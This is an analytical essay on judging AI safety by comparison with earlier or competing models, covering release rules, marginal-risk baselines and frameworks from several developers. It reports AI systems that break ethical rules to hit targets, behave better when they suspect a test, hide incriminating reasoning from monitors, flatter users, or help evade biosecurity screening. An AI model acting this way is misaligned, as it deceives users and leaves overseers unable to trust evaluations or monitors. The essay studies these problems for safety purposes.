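The evidence doesn't show that newer models reliably behave better than their predecessors, so beating a predecessor may not be an easy test. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives models tasks with a performance target that they can reach more easily by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. Of the nine successors it compared with earlier generations, five were less misaligned and four were more misaligned.

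That is about what we would expect if each new release were equally likely to be better or worse. But nine comparisons are too few to be sure. Even if 75% of all successors were improvements, a sample of nine would include five or fewer improvements about one time in six. The count also gives small changes the same weight as large ones.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used the same 726 adversarial prompts to test an older and a newer model from each of four families, all of which handle images as well as text. Attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models than against their predecessors, and somewhat less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. Comparing each model only with its predecessor would therefore rank Pixtral ahead of Claude, even though Claude remained the safest family and Pixtral the most vulnerable.

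Recent releases also show gains and losses within a single model. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without the safeguards used in production, it helped with legitimate security work most often of the models tested and refused malicious requests least often.

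Comparisons between generations become harder to interpret when the new model is better at recognizing tests. The LessWrong essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2. Signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test, and that this affected a substantive choice, appeared in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The essay criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of how this awareness changed behaviour. Suppose two models misbehave in 10% of cases when they don't suspect a test and never when they do. If they suspect a test in 32% and 43% of cases, their measured rates of misbehaviour would be 6.8% and 5.7%. The second model would appear to misbehave 16% less often, even though both behave the same outside tests.

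Monitoring has the same weakness. Comparing two models by their number of flags is fair only if the monitor works equally well on both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. As a hypothetical example, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean two thirds as much misbehaviour. However, much of OpenAI's evidence that Astra is harder to monitor comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

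### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o even though it had passed its comparisons with the old version. The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

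A modest change in the mix of rewards can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and feedback 20%, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. With a KL penalty strength of 0.1 and a reference model that favours neither answer, the best policy would be frank 98% of the time under the first mix and 12% under the second.

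Some expert testers had doubts about the update, but offline evaluations and A/B tests were favourable. OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

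The A/B test compared the right two models, but user approval was the wrong measure. Experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues showed that users often like flattery, so this fault could raise approval. Rare harms would also have barely changed the approval rate. Suppose each version has 10,000 conversations, and approval rises from 70% to 72%. If the new version seriously misleads one user in 1,000, that affects ten conversations, which can change the approval rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

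A direct test of sycophancy could have caught the problem by comparing the new version with the old one or by checking it against a fixed limit, and the two methods would not always agree. If the old version endorses 10% of users' harmful plans and the new version endorses 30%, a comparison shows that the rate has tripled. A limit of 20% also blocks the new version, but a limit of 40% lets it through. A limit of 5% blocks both versions, which a comparison can't do because it treats the old version's 10% as acceptable. Restoring the old version removed the increase in sycophancy but didn't establish that the earlier level was low enough.

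Comparison with a predecessor worked better in the autumn of 2026, when the outside testing group SecureBio examined an OpenAI model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that asks for help evading the screening meant to prevent biological misuse. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, whereas pre-release versions of GPT-6 Astra had refused. Variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio received access on October 26 and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test, and released the model publicly on November 17, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Unlike the testers who felt GPT-4o was slightly off, SecureBio had a specific test with a clear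 right answer, so it could show that the new model was both worse than the old one and failing outright.

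## Release rules that compare a new model with existing ones

Companies and regulators also write comparisons with existing models into rules that set in advance how much testing and protection a new model needs. Many of these rules concern marginal risk, the difference between a model's risk and a chosen baseline. Absolute risk is the model's total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that traditional safety engineering compares a system's risk before and after its own protections are added. Marginal risk instead compares the world with the new model to an alternative that someone has to choose.

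### Five baselines

Suppose a certain kind of attack has a 1.6% chance of happening each year once a new model is on the market. The table uses invented figures to show the model's marginal risk under four baselines.

| World used as the baseline | Chance of an attack | Marginal risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| Only the AI available in 2023 | 1.1% | 0.50 |
| Today, with the developer's previous model | 1.4% | 0.20 |
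| Today, with a competitor's less protected model as well | 1.55% | 0.05 |

The fifth common baseline is human performance. It gives a difference in skill, which someone still has to convert into a probability of harm.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call baselines like the first two "pre-AI". A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, as in the last row. They found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which kind they used. They worry that under a post-AI baseline every model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

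The choice of baseline also depends on the kind of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favors marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI creates. It also advises stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the no-AI baseline from historical rates, case studies and expert review, but notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. Without AI, there is no chance of losing control of an AI system, so the marginal risk equals the total risk and can look smaller only if the new model is compared with other AI models.

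A baseline can remove a risk from an assessment. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) compare letting anyone download a model's parameters with keeping them proprietary. They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. A companion framework sets limits for that risk.

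### The European Union's safe reference model

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a detailed rule of this kind. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, normally requires a developer to fully assess the risks of each of its most advanced models. The requirements are lighter if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Developers make the comparison separately for each risk, so a model could be a reference for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

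A safe reference model has to meet all three of these conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Chapter's publication, or it has completed the full assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and a report delivered to the EU's AI Office.
2. The developer has enough insight into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

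A model can meet the first condition by being on the market instead of being assessed. The Chapter assumes that developers have enough insight into their own models, so a developer's older model qualifies unless there is reason to think it unsafe. The lack of such a reason is weak evidence of safety if nobody has tested the model thoroughly. A competitor's closed model would rarely qualify, because the developer would need all the information required for a full assessment, including its parameters.

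The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. Third, the developer must know of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and have no other reason to expect an increase. Developers may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, but they must leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

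Higher scores count against a model, so a much more capable one can't qualify by comparison with a model from early 2025. The allowance for older models mainly helps developers release smaller or cheaper models. A newer model that has completed the full assessment can serve as a reference for its smaller versions.

If a model passes the test, its developer doesn't need to get an independent external evaluation before release, give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer also doesn't have to update that report every six months. Passing doesn't by itself permit a release, because the developer must still judge the risks acceptable. It must also justify the comparison to the AI Office.

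### Can an exempted model become a reference?

Suppose model A completes the full assessment, model B qualifies as similarly safe, and the developer wants to use B as the reference for model C. The Chapter neither explicitly allows nor forbids this. Whether the developer can do so depends on whether B has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process".

The stronger reading is that B has not. If A loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find B another reference or to complete the "previously exempted" parts of B's full assessment. That wording treats the exempted parts as unfinished, which would disqualify B. The Chapter's purpose of assessing and mitigating risk, which is meant to guide its interpretation, also supports this reading. One could still argue that B has done everything the process requires, because the requirement for external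 evaluation contains an exception for similarly safe models.

If regulators did accept chains, drift would probably be slow, because each model could add only an immaterial amount of risk, but several such increases can add up to a material one. Comparing C directly with A avoids this problem.

The Chapter's security rules use competitors' models as a baseline more explicitly. Developers don't have to apply its protections against theft to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little. This baseline rises whenever somebody releases a stronger open model, and, as Tse and colleagues point out, nobody can withdraw an open release.

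### How tolerated increases add up

Suppose a rule allows each new model to be up to 5% riskier than the last, and every release uses the full allowance. After *n* releases, the risk is 1.05^*n* times the original.

| Release | Increase over the last model | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 4th | 5% | 22% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |
| 20th | 5% | 165% |

A developer who looks only at the middle column sees the same small number every time. The rule permits the drift even if the developer measures every change perfectly, whereas the gradual decline in the last section went unnoticed because each change was too small to detect reliably. A limit of 20% above the original model would stop the fourth release.

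Comparing with competitors' models speeds this up. A company that releases two models a year takes five years to make ten releases. If five such companies each measure against the riskiest model on the market, the same ten steps take one year. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make overall risk grow exponentially. It rejects making open-weight releases depend on comparisons with a developer's previous open release.

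Medicine has the same problem with non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. Suppose the original drug cures 70% of patients, a placebo cures 50%, and the margin is 5 percentage points. If each new drug is compared with the one approved before it, and is 5 points worse, the fourth successor is no better than the placebo. Statisticians call this biocreep. The usual protection is to compare each new drug with the best established treatment.

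A company can also move a baseline by rewriting its rule. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found that Google DeepMind once set a threshold for automated AI research at a substantial acceleration over 2020–2024 rates, for example a doubling. A later version refers only to "historical rates". If the rate of progress grows by 20% a year, it passes double the original rate in the fourth year, but it never reaches double the rate of the last year or two, which is another way to read "historical".

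Zhu traced commitments through twelve revisions of companies' safety frameworks. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to a less binding place. Where companies published accounts of their revisions, those accounts did not fully identify 64% of the material changes. AI models did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the percentages are less certain than the direction of the findings. An auditor who reads only the latest version will treat each weakened commitment as the standard.

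### What the companies' frameworks allow

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, reviewed the 13 safety frameworks that developers had published by October 2025. At least six of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred to risk relative to competitors' models, some only implicitly. Amazon's, for instance, counted only the help a model gives beyond existing tools, which might include other models.

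Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model meets the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". If two companies each release a model that is sufficient on its own, neither model meets the threshold, because the catastrophe could still occur with the other. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully claim that its precautions would have made no difference, yet courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

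Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In 2023 it allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) goes further by separating what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It concedes that this had not yet happened.

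The current policy also restricts how Anthropic may use the argument. The company must report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its marginal contribution is small. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

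Anthropic also uses competitors to set a higher standard. If all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions and to delay its own models until it can. It makes a similar promise to delay when it has a clear lead. But if it has no such lead and even one of those competitors can't make that case, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

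OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, still the latest version in Zhu's September 2026 count. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions. OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that the situation has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is easy to meet if the other developer has almost no safeguards, so most of the protection comes from the judgement about overall risk.

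Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Williams and colleagues quote, allowed the company to adjust security levels if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. It also said some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. This wording may have changed in version 3.1, the latest edition (April 2026), since Zhu counted 27 material changes between the two versions.

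### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so estimates of their absolute probability are very uncertain. Comparison can work even when nobody knows the right answers. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) consider organizations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system but can't check the accuracy of either, perhaps because outcomes take years to appear. Suppose the old and new systems make the same decision in 950 of 1,000 cases. Their error rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points, and experts need to examine only the 50 disagreements to tell which system is better. The 950 shared decisions could still contain any number of errors.

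A safeguard that competitors lack may also prevent little harm. Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse a model and its safeguards stop them all, but a competitor offers an equally capable model without safeguards. If 95 of them use the competitor's model instead, the safeguards keep only five people from misusing a model. The developer might do more good by spending the money on something else.

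Williams and colleagues say this argument depends on three conditions. People who want to misuse a model must know that the competitor's model can help them, and they must be able to switch to it easily. If only half of the 100 know about it and half of those manage to switch, the safeguards prevent 75 attempts instead of five. The third condition is that the two models are no more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

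The argument is weaker for accidents, because harm grows with the number of users. If an unprotected model seriously harms one user in a million, a competitor with 10 million users harms ten people. A company with 100 million users that drops the same protection harms another 100.

The developer also has to know what its competitor has done. If it overestimates the other model's capabilities or misses safeguards that aren't visible from outside, weaker protection would look harmless. Even a developer's own model is hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

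Marginal risk can be misleading even when every estimate is correct, because it understates a developer's responsibility most when the total risk is highest. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Marginal Risk is BS*, one participant suggests that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total. This is about right for small, independent risks. If three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97%, and removing one developer lowers it by 0.98 points. But another participant raises the case of three developers at 80% each, where the total is 99.2% and removing one lowers it by only 3.2 points. Each developer could accurately report a marginal risk of 3.2 points while having an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe itself.

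### "Globally at least as good"

Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, but rarely to justify weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because the rule allows no increase in danger, risk can't build up over successive systems, and any improvement becomes part of the standard for the next one. By contrast, a clause that lets a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones takes the worst performer as its reference. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept less safety because a competitor had caused more deaths.

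The EU's test for similarly safe models is closer to the transport rule, since it allows no material increase in risk. Under both, total harm can still grow as use increases. The transport rule also depends on an existing system whose level of danger people have accepted after long experience, and no such system exists for loss of control over AI.
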